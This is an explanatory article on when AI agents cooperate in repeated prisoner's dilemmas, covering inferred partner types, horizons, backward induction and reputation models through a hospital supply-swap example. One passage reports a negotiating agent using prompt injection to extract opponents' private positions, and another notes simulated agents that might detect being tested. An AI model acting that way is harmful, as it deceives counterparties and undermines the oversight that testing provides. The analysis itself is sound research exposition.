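# Cooperation between AI agents that can infer each other's type and horizon

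## What does it mean for agents to infer each other's type and horizon?

Game theory studies decisions whose outcome depends on what someone else decides. One of its oldest questions is when parties who could each gain by cheating will cooperate. The answer depends largely on what each party knows about the other, especially what kind of agent it faces (the other's type) and how long the two will go on dealing with each other (the horizon). Game theorists first asked this question about people, firms and states, and it now also applies to AI agents, which are programs that act on someone's behalf with little supervision.

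Suppose two hospitals each use an AI purchasing agent, and the agents swap surplus supplies every Monday. Each agent can send good stock, or keep it and send supplies that are about to expire, and the receiving hospital finds out only when it opens the boxes. Either hospital may replace its agent at any time without notice. Whether an agent should deal honestly this Monday depends on two things it cannot see: whether the other agent returns good treatment or takes whatever it can get, and how many Mondays are left.

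The example is invented, but it resembles how agents are already used. Agents already negotiate supplier contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). In *Project Deal*, the AI company Anthropic set up a market among its staff in which its Claude models represented both buyer and seller. NDTV's *Anthropic Ran Strange AI Marketplace With Agents Buying And Selling* describes how the agents listed goods, haggled and closed deals without human intervention during the week it ran in 2025.

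### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

Each Monday's swap is a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here, cooperating means sending sound stock, and defecting means sending the expiring boxes. These are the usual payoffs, with the agent's own payoff first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
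|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out the traditional names for the four payoffs: temptation (5), reward (3), punishment (1) and sucker's payoff (0). Defecting earns 5 rather than 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the partner defects. Because defecting earns more in both cases, two agents who meet once and reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other also earns less than mutual cooperation, averaging 2.5 each per round.

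Knowing the partner better does not change this. An agent certain that its partner will cooperate has even more to gain by defecting. Information about a partner can support cooperation only when the partner's behavior depends in some way on the agent's own, and in a single round between strangers it does not.

Repetition creates that dependence, because when the same players face the same choice every round, each can use its current move to reward or punish what the other did before. A strategy in a repeated game is a rule that gives a move for every possible history. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects once, then defects forever. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Over ten rounds, two players using either rule earn 30 points each, while a player who always defects against one of them gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine,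 for a total of 14.

Grim trigger and tit-for-tat are both reciprocators, meaning agents that cooperate with cooperators and punish defection, but they respond differently to accidents. If one box of expired gloves goes out by mistake, two grim-trigger agents end up defecting permanently, at 1 point a round. Two tit-for-tat agents alternate in retaliating, which is bad but not as bad as permanent defection. Forgiveness does not fully solve the problem in a short game. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin, 2025) argues that when few rounds remain, even a forgiving partner may not have time to resume cooperating.

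An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Two agents that always defect are in equilibrium in any version of this game, but two grim-trigger agents are in equilibrium only in some versions. If both know that the tenth round is the last, either can cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, scoring 32 points instead of the 30 it would get by always cooperating. Backward induction (reasoning from the last round to the first) then extends the incentive to defect to every earlier round.

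### What counts as a type

The economist John Harsanyi introduced types in 1967 to analyse games in which players lack information about one another. He gave each player one of several possible types, drawn with probabilities that all the players know. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) notes that Harsanyi's types governed both what a player wants and how it plays.

Later authors have often kept only half of this. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) models a type as a private table of payoffs. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) treats it as a complete specification of behaviour, which takes the history so far and returns a probability for each possible move. An agent that learns its partner's payoffs knows what the partner wants, but not whether the partner punishes cheating. If the agent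 learns the decision rule instead, it can predict the partner's next move but may not know what goal the move serves. In the broad sense, which covers both, an agent's type is the set of lasting features that determine how it plays, including its goals, decision rule, program and, for an AI system, the underlying model.

### Three things called "horizon"

Writers on repeated games use "horizon" for at least three quantities, and arguments about one of them often fail for the others.

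In the simplest sense, an agent's horizon is the number of rounds it believes remain, since it acts on its beliefs. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) had language models play a prisoner's dilemma that always ended after 15 rounds, but the prompts told them nothing about the length. The first version of the study compared their cooperation with what rational players would do if they knew which round was last. The second version correctly withdrew that comparison, because a game with a fixed but unannounced end is still one of unknown length to its players.

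When the number of rounds is uncertain, it is usually described by a continuation probability, δ, which is the chance that another round follows the present one. The expected number of rounds, counting the present one, is 1/(1 − δ). *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reproduces reasoning in which Google's Gemini got this number wrong. The game had a 75% chance of stopping after each round, so its expected length was 1.33 rounds, but Gemini put it at four and decided to open with cooperation. Against a grim-trigger partner, this mistake changes which strategy scores higher. Over an expected 1.33 rounds, steady cooperation earns 4 points and defection earns 5.33, whereas over an expected four rounds, cooperation earns 12 and defection earns 8.

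Patience is the weight an agent gives to later payoffs. An agent that values next week's points at 90% of this week's, and the following week's at 81%, weights future payoffs the same way as a fully patient agent that sees a 90% chance of another round each time. Textbooks therefore often write δ for both patience and the chance of another round, although they are different facts about the world. A partner can learn about an upcoming replacement from the hospital's tender notices, but those notices don't show how patient the agent is.

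Foresight is how many rounds before the end an agent learns when the game will end. Heller (2015), in *Three steps ahead*, models all these quantities separately. The length of the game is random, with δ close to 1. Every round counts equally, so impatience plays no part. Each player chooses a foresight level at the start, and a player with level three learns the true length three rounds before the last. The economist Philippe Jehiel used a related idea, summarised in *Bounded rationality in a dynamic alternate game* (2013), in which a player forecasts only a fixed number of moves ahead and picks the action with the best average payoff over those moves. Jehiel's player never considers what lies beyond its forecast, while Heller's knows from the start that the game will end but doesn't yet know when.

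Most other models use only one sense of "horizon". Backward induction needs a known number of rounds, and so does the 1982 model of Kreps and colleagues, in which doubt about the partner's type keeps cooperation going. The classic results on infinitely repeated games use δ, interpreted as either patience or the chance that the game continues. Designers normally give agents that learn by trial and error a fixed degree of patience. Experimenters who test language models usually state a number of rounds or a chance of stopping after each round in the prompt, or leave both out. Models of agents that read each other's programs mostly cover a single round and have no horizon.

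### How an agent can learn about its partner

The most common evidence is the partner's past moves. Albrecht and Stone describe a procedure in which an agent starts with a list of possible types and a probability for each, and after every move shifts probability towards the types more likely to have made it. If the hospital's agent starts out thinking its partner is equally likely to be a reciprocator, which sends sound stock nine times in ten, or an opportunist, which does so three times in ten, one sound delivery raises the probability of a reciprocator to 75%, a second to 90% and a third to 96%. Learning is that fast only if the true type, or something close to it, is on the list. An opportunist that always sends sound stock until December and then cheats would fool this agent, because that type isn't on its list.

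An agent can also learn about its partner from the partner's moves towards third parties. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) discusses image scoring, a rule under which an agent looks at its partner's last few actions towards others and defects if too many of them were defections. Because the rule only counts defections, an agent using it cannot distinguish a partner that punished a cheat from one that cheated. More generally, past moves don't show what the partner would do in situations that have not come up.

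An agent can also declare its identity, including its maker, its model and its owner's wishes. These declarations can be false, so some designs have agents signal their types through their moves instead. Loftin and colleagues describe a handshake in which agents use their first few moves as a code for their types and then play in an agreed way. An imposter could copy the code, so each agent tracks how much worse it has done than if it had always played the best single move, and switches to a safe strategy once that loss passes a set limit.

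In Heller's model, each player sees the other's foresight level with probability p and otherwise learns nothing. Heller has in mind that a player might glimpse the other's past behaviour or notice a trait that goes along with foresight. The two players' signals are independent, so an agent that has seen its partner's type still does not know whether the partner has seen its own.

Source code reveals far more. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the simplest example, a program called CliqueBot that cooperates if and only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots cooperate even in a single round, because each one's move depends on the other's code. When neither side gains by submitting a different program, the pair forms a program equilibrium. But working out what a program will do may take a long calculation or a proof, even with the code in hand, and the reader must trust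 that the code shown is the code that will run. The more basic obstacle is getting access to the code, which Loftin and colleagues assume agents from different companies will not have.

An agent that cannot understand its partner's code may still be able to run it. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn its actual move. In their main example, an investor can spend $7,000 to test an AI assistant before trusting it with $100,000. The simulation reveals the assistant's move but not the reasons for it, and it works only if the simulated agent cannot tell that it is being tested or cannot act on that knowledge. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) makes use of this uncertainty. Before the agents play, a device shows both of them a simulated run of their own game,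 so each has to consider that it may itself be in a simulation.

Finally, two agents may know that they run the same model. In Anthropic's market, one agent wrote of some goods finding their way to "a fellow Claude". An agent that knows this can learn a good deal about the other by asking what it would do in the other's place, but it learns little about what the other is trying to get. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace* reports that Claude interviewed the 69 employees about their target prices and the negotiating style they wanted before trading began. Two copies of one model can therefore have opposed instructions, in which case they share only part of a type in Harsanyi's sense.

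Nearly all of these methods are better at revealing type than horizon. Nothing in the hospital agent's code or weights records when the hospital will replace it.

### Why inference can help or hurt

A reciprocator gains from recognising another reciprocator, because it can then cooperate without fear of being exploited. Recognising a partner's type also helps an agent find partners it can exploit. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a set of test scenarios for learning agents built by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, includes a repeated prisoner's dilemma against partners of various types. The best strategy against a partner that typically cooperates whatever happens is to defect. *Hypothetical Minds* (2024), which tests language-model agents on such scenarios, also describes a partner that defects until someone punishes it and then switches to tit-for-tat. The best reply to that partner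 is to defect for a while so that it switches.

A pushover and a grim-trigger agent behave identically as long as their partner cooperates. Only a defection can tell them apart, and it permanently ends cooperation with a grim-trigger agent. Suppose the hospital's agent faces a one-in-ten chance each week that the trading stops, so it expects ten rounds. Steady cooperation is worth 30 points, while defecting from now on is worth 50 against a pushover and 14 against grim trigger. Defecting therefore has the higher expected value if the agent thinks the chance of a pushover is above 4 in 9, or about 44%. With three expected rounds the threshold falls to 25%, and with two any chance of a pushover is enough, because the agent has less future cooperation to lose. Testing a tit-for-tat agent is less risky, since a tester who defects once and then returns to cooperation loses at most a point.

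Inferring an agent's goals can also harm that agent. In a negotiation contest that PYMNTS describes, one of the strongest agents used prompt injection, which hides instructions in another model's input, to make its opponents reveal their private negotiating positions. This was a successful inference of type in Loftin's sense, but it was not cooperative.

Anticipating the end of a game can do similar damage between partners who mean well. *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (2015) models a repeated game in which an investor sends money to a trustee, who may send some back. Each player infers from the other's moves how much guilt the other feels about unequal shares. Pairs with strong guilt cooperate, and they start cooperating sooner when both plan further ahead. Yet the investors who plan furthest tend to cut their offers before the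 game ends. They never quite rule out that a well-behaved trustee is merely being pragmatic, even though the trustee is the guilty type and their own estimates suggest as much.

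## When does the length of an interaction allow cooperation?

### A known last round

Suppose the two hospitals agree on exactly ten Monday swaps and tell their agents so. On the tenth Monday neither agent has any later trade to protect, so each does what it would do in a single round and sends the expiring boxes. On the ninth Monday both agents can predict that the other will defect the following week whatever they do now, so they have no reason to send sound stock and both defect then too. The same reasoning applies to the eighth Monday and each one before it, back to the first. Each agent ends up with 10 points instead of the 30 it would have earned if both had cooperated throughout.

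This argument, called backward induction, gives the same result for a contract of any known length, even a thousand rounds. The game theorist Abraham Neyman notes in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that every equilibrium of a prisoners' dilemma repeated a known number of times leads to defection in every round, even if the players can coordinate through a shared random signal.

The argument depends on several assumptions. Every round must be the same prisoner's dilemma, so that mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the last one. Each agent must care only about its own points, and must be able to count the rounds so that it can behave differently in the last. Both agents must be rational and know which round is last. Their rationality and the timing of the last round must also be common knowledge, meaning that each agent knows them, knows that the other knows them, and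 so on without limit.

Common knowledge is the most demanding of these. To defect in the last of ten rounds, an agent needs only to be rational and to know that the round is the last. To defect in the ninth, it must also know that its partner is rational and knows when the game ends. To defect in the eighth, it must also know that its partner knows the same about it. Each earlier round adds a layer of knowledge about the other agent, so defecting in the first round takes nine layers.

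*Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Lindgren and Verendel, 2013) recounts the economist Robert Aumann's proof that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome. The proof leaves open what an agent should think if its partner cooperates in the first round. Such a partner is evidently not following the argument, and the agent might profit by cooperating with it for a while. But no rule for when to stop can be best, because a rule that stops one round earlier beats it.

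Lindgren and Verendel simulated a population in which high-scoring strategies spread and mutation keeps reintroducing the others. When every strategy cooperated conditionally up to some set round, the population settled on defection as long as mutation was rare. They then added strategies that cooperate twice whatever the partner does, to invite cooperation, and strategies that defect first but respond to such an invitation. Defection from the first round was still the only equilibrium outcome, but for a large range of payoffs the population went through recurring cycles rather than settling there.

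### An uncertain last round

Backward induction has nowhere to start if the game has no last possible round. Let δ be the chance of another swap after each one, and suppose both agents use grim trigger. An agent that keeps cooperating earns 3 points in each of an expected 1/(1 − δ) rounds. An agent that defects now earns 5 points once and then 1 point in each later round, of which it expects δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

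3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. For other payoffs, the threshold is the temptation minus the reward, divided by the temptation minus the punishment.

| δ | Expected rounds | Total from cooperating | Total from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 14 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 4 | 5.33 |

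The comparison is the same in every round, because an agent in round 50 has the same prospects as it had in round 1. The threat of punishment is also credible, because once one agent has switched to permanent defection, the other can do no better than to defect too.

More forgiving strategies need a longer horizon. Against tit-for-tat, an agent can defect once, accept one round of punishment and then return to cooperation. The agent gains 2 points now and loses 3 in the next round if there is one, so defecting raises its expected score unless δ is at least 2/3.

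Length alone therefore does not determine whether agents can cooperate. Two agents can sustain cooperation when the expected number of rounds is only two, but not when they know there will be exactly a thousand. Backward induction also applies when an upper limit on the number of rounds is common knowledge. If the hospitals' contract lapses after at most 50 swaps, both agents will defect in the fiftieth if they reach it, and therefore in every earlier swap too, even if trading would probably have stopped much sooner.

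### Why cooperation is only one of many equilibria

A high enough δ makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Constant defection is an equilibrium at every δ. As Fudenberg and Karreskog (2022) point out in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, repetition can add equilibria but cannot remove this one.

Indefinite repetition adds many equilibria. Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, state the folk theorem, the standard result for equally patient players. Any pair of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium if the players are patient enough, provided the game can produce that pair and each player gets at least what it could secure against a hostile partner. In the swap game, an agent can always secure 1 point a round by defecting. The theorem therefore covers steady cooperation at 3 points each, but it also covers one hospital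 always sending sound stock while the other does so only every second week. The honest hospital then averages 1.5 points and the other 4. The honest hospital's agent accepts this because the alternative is permanent defection at 1 point a round.

*Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* (Rasmusen, 1992) shows that almost any behaviour observed over a finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game is consistent with equilibrium. A pair of agents that has defected for ten rounds and a pair that has cooperated for ten may both be in equilibrium in the same game. Even an agent that knows its partner's horizon exactly must therefore find out which equilibrium the partner expects to play, which depends on the partner's type.

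People seem to respond to this uncertainty. Fudenberg and Karreskog pooled 161 laboratory sessions of 2,612 participants playing prisoner's dilemmas with a random end. They found little support for the idea that people cooperate whenever δ passes the equilibrium threshold. A stricter threshold predicted behaviour better. This threshold is the δ at which grim trigger becomes the best choice for a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to use grim trigger or always defect. With the hospitals' payoffs, it is 0.6. Unlike the equilibrium threshold, it depends on the sucker's payoff, which matters to anyone unsure whether the partner will cooperate.

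When δ was below the stricter threshold, participants earned more by opening with defection than with cooperation in all but one session. A δ above the threshold did not guarantee cooperation. Fudenberg and Karreskog also simulated groups of 14 players over 10,000 games. With δ about 0.11 above the threshold, 90% of the groups ended with cooperation rates between 0% and 79%.

### Partners with different horizons

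Two agents may differ in patience, or in how long they believe the trading will last. Suppose the swaps never stop, but one agent values each week at 90% of the week before and the other at 40%. Under grim trigger, the patient agent values cooperating at 30 points and defecting at 14, so it prefers to cooperate. The impatient agent values cooperating at 5 and defecting at 5.67, so it defects. If the patient agent foresees this, it has no reason to cooperate either. Cooperation holds only if each agent's own δ meets the condition, so it depends on the agent with the shorter horizon.

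The agents' chances of replacement work differently, because replacing either agent ends the trade for both. If each agent independently has a 70% chance of still being there next Monday, the chance of another swap is only 49%, which is just below the threshold even though 70% is above it.

Players who differ in patience can also gain by trading payoffs across time, as Lehrer and Pauzner show. The impatient player takes more at the start and the patient one takes more later. Suppose the patient agent values each week at 90% of the week before, and the impatient agent at 30%. In the first week the impatient agent defects while the patient one cooperates, and then they swap roles permanently. The patient agent's total is 45 points, compared with 30 from steady cooperation, and the impatient agent's is 5, compared with 4.29.

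Both agents prefer this plan at the start, but it collapses in the second week. By then the impatient agent has received its reward and would get 0 points a week forever by keeping to the plan, whereas it could guarantee itself 1 by defecting. Lehrer and Pauzner prove that many trades of this kind cannot be sustained in any equilibrium, however patient the players are.

The trade can work if neither player gains by breaking it in the later phase. In *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023) had people play a repeated game with two ways to coordinate. Each way gave one player 6 points and the other 1, and failing to coordinate gave both nothing. In one version, the impatient player had a 30% chance of continuing after each round and the patient player had a 90% chance. The players could chat beforehand. In nearly all games, the impatient player got the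 6 points for the first two or three rounds and the patient player got them from then on. The impatient player had no reason to break the deal later, since 1 point is better than none. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player whose partner defects always does better by defecting too.

### Finite games that still allow cooperation

Backward induction gives a definite answer only if its assumptions hold exactly. That answer may not hold if an agent is unsure of its partner's type, cannot count the rounds, or is even slightly unsure when the interaction will end.

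By 1987, game theorists had shown that players can cooperate in equilibrium in a finite game if each has private information about the number of rounds. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in repeated games when the number of stages is not commonly known*, then showed that a small amount of uncertainty is enough. In his game, the players always know the length, T, to within a fixed margin, and with probability 1 − ε they know it exactly. Each also knows what the other knows, and so on for about εT layers. With 1,000 rounds and an ε of 1%, there are about ten layers. Each layer extends backward induction back by one more round, so ten layers undermine cooperation only near the end of the game.

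*Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012) describes an experiment in which one player in each pair received the true number of rounds and the other received a number five lower. A player who sees 15 knows that either the game has 15 rounds and the partner saw 10, or it has 20 rounds and the partner saw 20. A partner who saw 20 would have to allow for 25 rounds, and so on without limit. Both players therefore know that the game will end, but no last round is common knowledge. Defection in every round is an equilibrium outcome, and so is cooperation until the second-last round. Many participants did cooperate.

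*Privately Observed Time Horizons in Repeated Games* (Renault, 1997) gives a more general version. Each player knows an upper limit on the length but thinks the other may be overestimating it. If enough rounds remain and the players discount the future only a little, they can sustain any payoffs that both strictly prefer to those of a single-round equilibrium.

*Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) comes closest to the hospitals' situation. Each of two partners privately learns the date on which it will leave, and the partnership ends when the first one leaves, so each knows a date by which the partnership must be over. An agent with two weeks left will defect in its final week. It still cooperates now, because it thinks its partner is probably staying longer and will cooperate next week if the agent cooperates now. If the leaving dates are independent, the partners need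 the same δ to cooperate as they would if neither knew its own date. If the dates were public, the partners would not cooperate at all.

Cooperation is harder when both agents may leave for the same reason, such as a merger of the two hospitals, because an agent that is about to leave then suspects that its partner is leaving too. Suppose an agent loses 1 point by helping and its partner gains 3. Simple trigger strategies can then sustain cooperation only if the chance of a shared leaving date is below one half. Salmi proves that cooperation can survive much stronger correlation in a more complex equilibrium, where the partners begin to defect at random as their leaving dates approach. If the partnership is likely to be long, average payoffs in this equilibrium are close to those of full cooperation for almost any chance of a shared date below 1. In these games, an agent should know its own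 horizon and stay at least a little unsure of its partner's.

Other results drop the assumption that agents can count the rounds. Neyman's *Bounded Complexity Justifies Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1985) is the early landmark. These results treat a player as a machine with a limited number of internal states, which serve as its memory. Grim trigger needs two states, one for "no defection so far" and one for "punish". Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth takes ten states, because the machine needs a different state for each round. Against grim trigger, a machine with nine states that defects must first do so by the ninth round. Waiting until then earns 24 + 5 + 1 = 30 points, no more than cooperating throughout.

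Limiting agents' memory does not reliably produce cooperation. Bavly and Peretz (2019) note in *Limits of correlation* that it can remove equilibrium outcomes as well as add them. In *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mor and Rosenschein object that many of these constructions use up a machine's memory on a complicated pattern of moves, which a little noise would disrupt. They limit time instead. In their game, each comparison takes as long as a round. Grim trigger makes one comparison per round, to see whether the partner cooperated. An agent that also checks whether the last round has come misses a move while doing so, and its partner punishes the pause as a defection. This protects cooperation only if thinking is slow relative to the game, and a purchasing agent with a week between swaps has plenty of time to count ten rounds.

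A recent theorem appears to allow cooperation even in short games. Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, uses simple Nash equilibrium, in which a player must apply one behavioural rule at every decision. Here the rule is to follow grim trigger with some probability and otherwise do the opposite of what it prescribes. The player can change this probability only for all rounds at once. Seven proves that two players who follow grim trigger with certainty are in this kind of equilibrium if (H − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R), where H is the number of rounds and T, R and P are the temptation, reward and punishment payoffs. With the hospitals' payoffs, the condition holds for three rounds or more.

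The theorem is correct, and a small case shows why. Suppose one player lowers the probability from 100% to 90% while the partner stays at 100%. Over two rounds, the player's expected total rises from 6 to 6.17. Over three rounds, it falls from 9 to 8.93, because the player now sometimes defects early and is then punished for two rounds. But an ordinary player could cooperate twice, defect in the third round and collect 11. Backward induction begins with that strategy, and Seven's concept rules it out. The result therefore applies to agents that cannot make their behaviour depend on the round number, which excludes an agent whose instructions include the number of rounds left.

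The payoffs may also change as the game goes on. *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games* (Milchtaich and Weiss, 2002) studies players for whom a history of cooperation makes defection steadily less attractive. If defection no longer benefits them by the late rounds, they can cooperate to the end, and fear of losing that late cooperation can keep them from defecting at the start.

### What people do when they know the last round

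In experiments with a known last round, people cooperate far more than backward induction predicts, and they usually stop shortly before the end. In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* (Selten and Stoecker, 1986), 35 students each played 25 ten-round games, with a new anonymous opponent every time. The students took a while to learn to cooperate. In the last five games, 96% of pairs cooperated for at least the first four rounds, and nearly all of them later switched to defecting until the end.

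Between the thirteenth game and the twenty-fifth, the average round in which students intended to first defect fell from 9.2 to 7.4. By the last game, group averages ranged from 5.5 to 9.0, and Selten and Stoecker left open whether cooperation would eventually disappear. Some of these figures are estimates, because students whose opponents defected first never carried out their plans. Selten and Stoecker inferred those plans from the students' written reasons and stated expectations.

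Later experiments seemed to disagree about whether experience makes people defect earlier. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalysed five of them, covering 340 people, and reported a new one. Participants in the new experiment played 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds. Mutual cooperation always paid 51 and mutual defection 39. With the "easy" payoffs, a lone defector got 63 and the cooperator 22. With the "difficult" payoffs, they got 87 and 5.

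Embrey and colleagues also calculated the minimum probability a player must assign to the partner using grim trigger, rather than always defecting, for grim trigger to be the better choice of the two. The table shows this probability for each version of the game, along with how often people cooperated.

| Version | Required chance of grim trigger | Round-one cooperation, games 1–15 | Round-one cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
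|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

A longer game seems to help mainly because it makes established cooperation worth more, while the risk of opening with cooperation stays the same. The two middle rows are evidence against another explanation, that people cooperate more in longer games because they find it hard to reason back through so many rounds. One game is twice as long as the other, but the required chance is the same, and round-one cooperation did not differ significantly between them. For the hospitals' ten known swaps, the required chance is only about 6%.

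Embrey and colleagues also explain why the earlier results conflicted. Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, most people learn to cooperate until a chosen round and defect from then on, which raises cooperation in the early rounds. They also learn to defect a little before they expect their partner to, so cooperation falls in the late rounds. In the easy eight-round game, among pairs whose cooperation lasted past the first round, the most common round for it to break down came about one round earlier for every ten games played.

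At that pace, unravelling can take a very long time. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each participant and simulated further play. In the easy eight-round game, more than 80% of simulated players still cooperated in the first round after 1,000 games, although the rate was slowly falling. In the other three versions, cooperation soon dropped below 10%. They also describe a 2017 experiment by Mao and colleagues, in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. Defection moved earlier at first, but partial cooperation had mostly stabilised by the end of the first week. About 40% of players sustained it by never defecting first, even when this cost them significantly.

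## Why can doubt about a partner's type keep cooperation going?

Backward induction makes two selfish agents defect throughout a game of known length, but only if each is sure that the other is selfish. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) proves that if there is a small chance that one player can only play tit-for-tat, both players cooperate for most of a long enough game, even if that player is actually selfish. The doubt makes cooperation worth the risk for the other player, so a selfish player benefits from preserving that doubt.

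### When cooperation is a good gamble

Suppose the hospitals have agreed on N swaps. One agent believes its partner plays grim trigger with probability q and otherwise always defects. The agent can defect throughout or open with cooperation. If both cooperate in the first round, the agent keeps cooperating until the last round and defects then. If the partner defects in the first round, the agent defects from the second round on. These are the agent's total points over ten rounds.

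| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent opens with cooperation | 32 | 9 |
| Agent always defects | 14 | 10 |

For any N, opening with cooperation gains 2N − 2 points against grim trigger and loses 1 point against constant defection. It is the better choice if q(2N − 2) ≥ 1 − q, which means that q must be at least 1/(2N − 1). For ten rounds that is 5.3%, and for fifty it is about 1%. (The 6% that follows from the measure Embrey and colleagues use is slightly higher because it assumes an agent that cooperates in the last round too.)

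This is a choice against fixed types, not an equilibrium, because the partner that always defects is not serving its own interests. It earns 14 points from an agent that opens with cooperation, but it would earn 28 if it acted like grim trigger for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. A selfish partner would therefore imitate the reciprocator, and the agent could no longer tell the two apart by their first move.

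### Why a selfish agent imitates a reciprocator

Kreps and colleagues account for this imitation. In their model, agent A is selfish, and both agents know it. Agent B is probably selfish too, but with probability q it can only play tit-for-tat. They solve the game using sequential equilibrium, in which every move must be the best one from that point on, given beliefs that the agents update from what they have seen.

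The proof compares what a selfish B gains by defecting with what it gains by waiting. With the hospitals' payoffs, and counting only points above the 1 per round that mutual defection pays, it runs as follows:

1. If B ever makes a move that tit-for-tat would not make, both agents know that B is selfish. Backward induction then applies, and both defect until the end.
2. If A defects, a selfish B defects in the next round, because cooperating would expose it.
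3. A can always cooperate until B defects and then defect for good. With n rounds left, this gains 2n points if B is a tit-for-tat player and loses at most 1 if B is selfish, so A can expect at least 2qn − 1. If A has just defected, it can still expect at least 2q(n − 1) − 2.
4. By playing tit-for-tat, a selfish B always ends up within 5 points of A, so B can expect at least 2q(n − 1) − 7.
5. Defecting now gives B at most 4 points and nothing afterwards. Cooperating costs it at most 1 point now and leaves it with at least 2q(n − 2) − 7 over the remaining rounds. B therefore prefers to imitate tit-for-tat whenever n is greater than 2 + 6/q.

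If q is 10%, a selfish B behaves exactly like a tit-for-tat player until 62 rounds remain, so A learns nothing about B's type before then. A may occasionally defect in those rounds, but each defection followed by a return to cooperation loses A a point, which limits how often it can defect. In every sequential equilibrium, the number of rounds in which either agent defects is below 10 + 32/q. For a q of 10%, that is 330 rounds, however long the game lasts. In any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for one agent without hurting the other, neither agent defects until about 63 rounds remain.

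The theorem assumes that both agents know N and q, see every move correctly and value all rounds equally. It also requires that taking turns exploiting each other gives the agents less than mutual cooperation, as it does here. Kreps and colleagues point out that their bounds are loose. With one set of payoffs, their bound allows defection in the last ten rounds even if B is certain to be a tit-for-tat player, although A should then defect only in the last round. For the hospitals' ten swaps and a q of 10%, the bound allows defection in every swap.

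*Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Cox, Jones and colleagues, 2015) works out the exact equilibrium for short games in which the players move in turn. Suppose A ships its boxes in the morning, and B opens them before sending its own. A tit-for-tat B then copies what A did that day. In the last swap, a selfish B always defects, so A cooperates only if it thinks the chance that B is tit-for-tat is at least 1/3. At exactly 1/3, A expects to earn 1 point whether it cooperates or defects.

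With two swaps left, a chance of 1/9 is enough. A selfish B cooperates just often enough that seeing cooperation raises A's estimate to 1/3. Counting both types, B cooperates a third of the time, which again gives A an expected 1 point. The threshold falls to 1/27 with three swaps left, and by another factor of three for each further swap.

If A starts with an estimate of 10%, both agents always cooperate for the first seven rounds. In the eighth, A still cooperates, but a selfish B defects one time in nine. If B cooperates, A cooperates half the time in the ninth round, and a selfish B then cooperates only a quarter of the time. A selfish B that reaches the tenth round without having defected defects in that round.

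### What a noisy signal changes

An agent may also get some evidence of its partner's type before play. In the earlier example, the agent faces fixed types for ten rounds, with q at 10%. Without such evidence, it opens with cooperation whatever its partner's type, because this earns an expected 11.3 points, while constant defection earns 10.4.

If the agent also gets a signal of its partner's type that is right 80% of the time, it sees a good signal for 80% of reciprocators and 20% of defectors, or 26% of all partners. A good signal raises the chance that the partner is a reciprocator to 31%, and a bad one lowers it to 2.7%, below the 5.3% threshold. The agent, which used to open by cooperating with everyone, now defects against the 74% of partners who draw a bad signal, including a fifth of the reciprocators.

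This raises the agent's expected score slightly, from 11.3 to 11.7. It lowers the reciprocators' average score much more, from 27 to 23.4, and reduces the share of pairs that establish cooperation from 10% to 8%.

The effect depends on the signal's accuracy and the agent's starting estimate. If the signal is right less than two-thirds of the time, even a bad signal leaves q above the threshold, so the agent ignores it. Just past two-thirds, the agent suddenly starts defecting against a third of the reciprocators. It makes fewer of these mistakes as accuracy improves, and none with a perfect signal. An agent that starts with a q of 3% would defect against everyone without a signal, but a good signal with 80% accuracy raises q to 11%, which is enough for the agent to cooperate.

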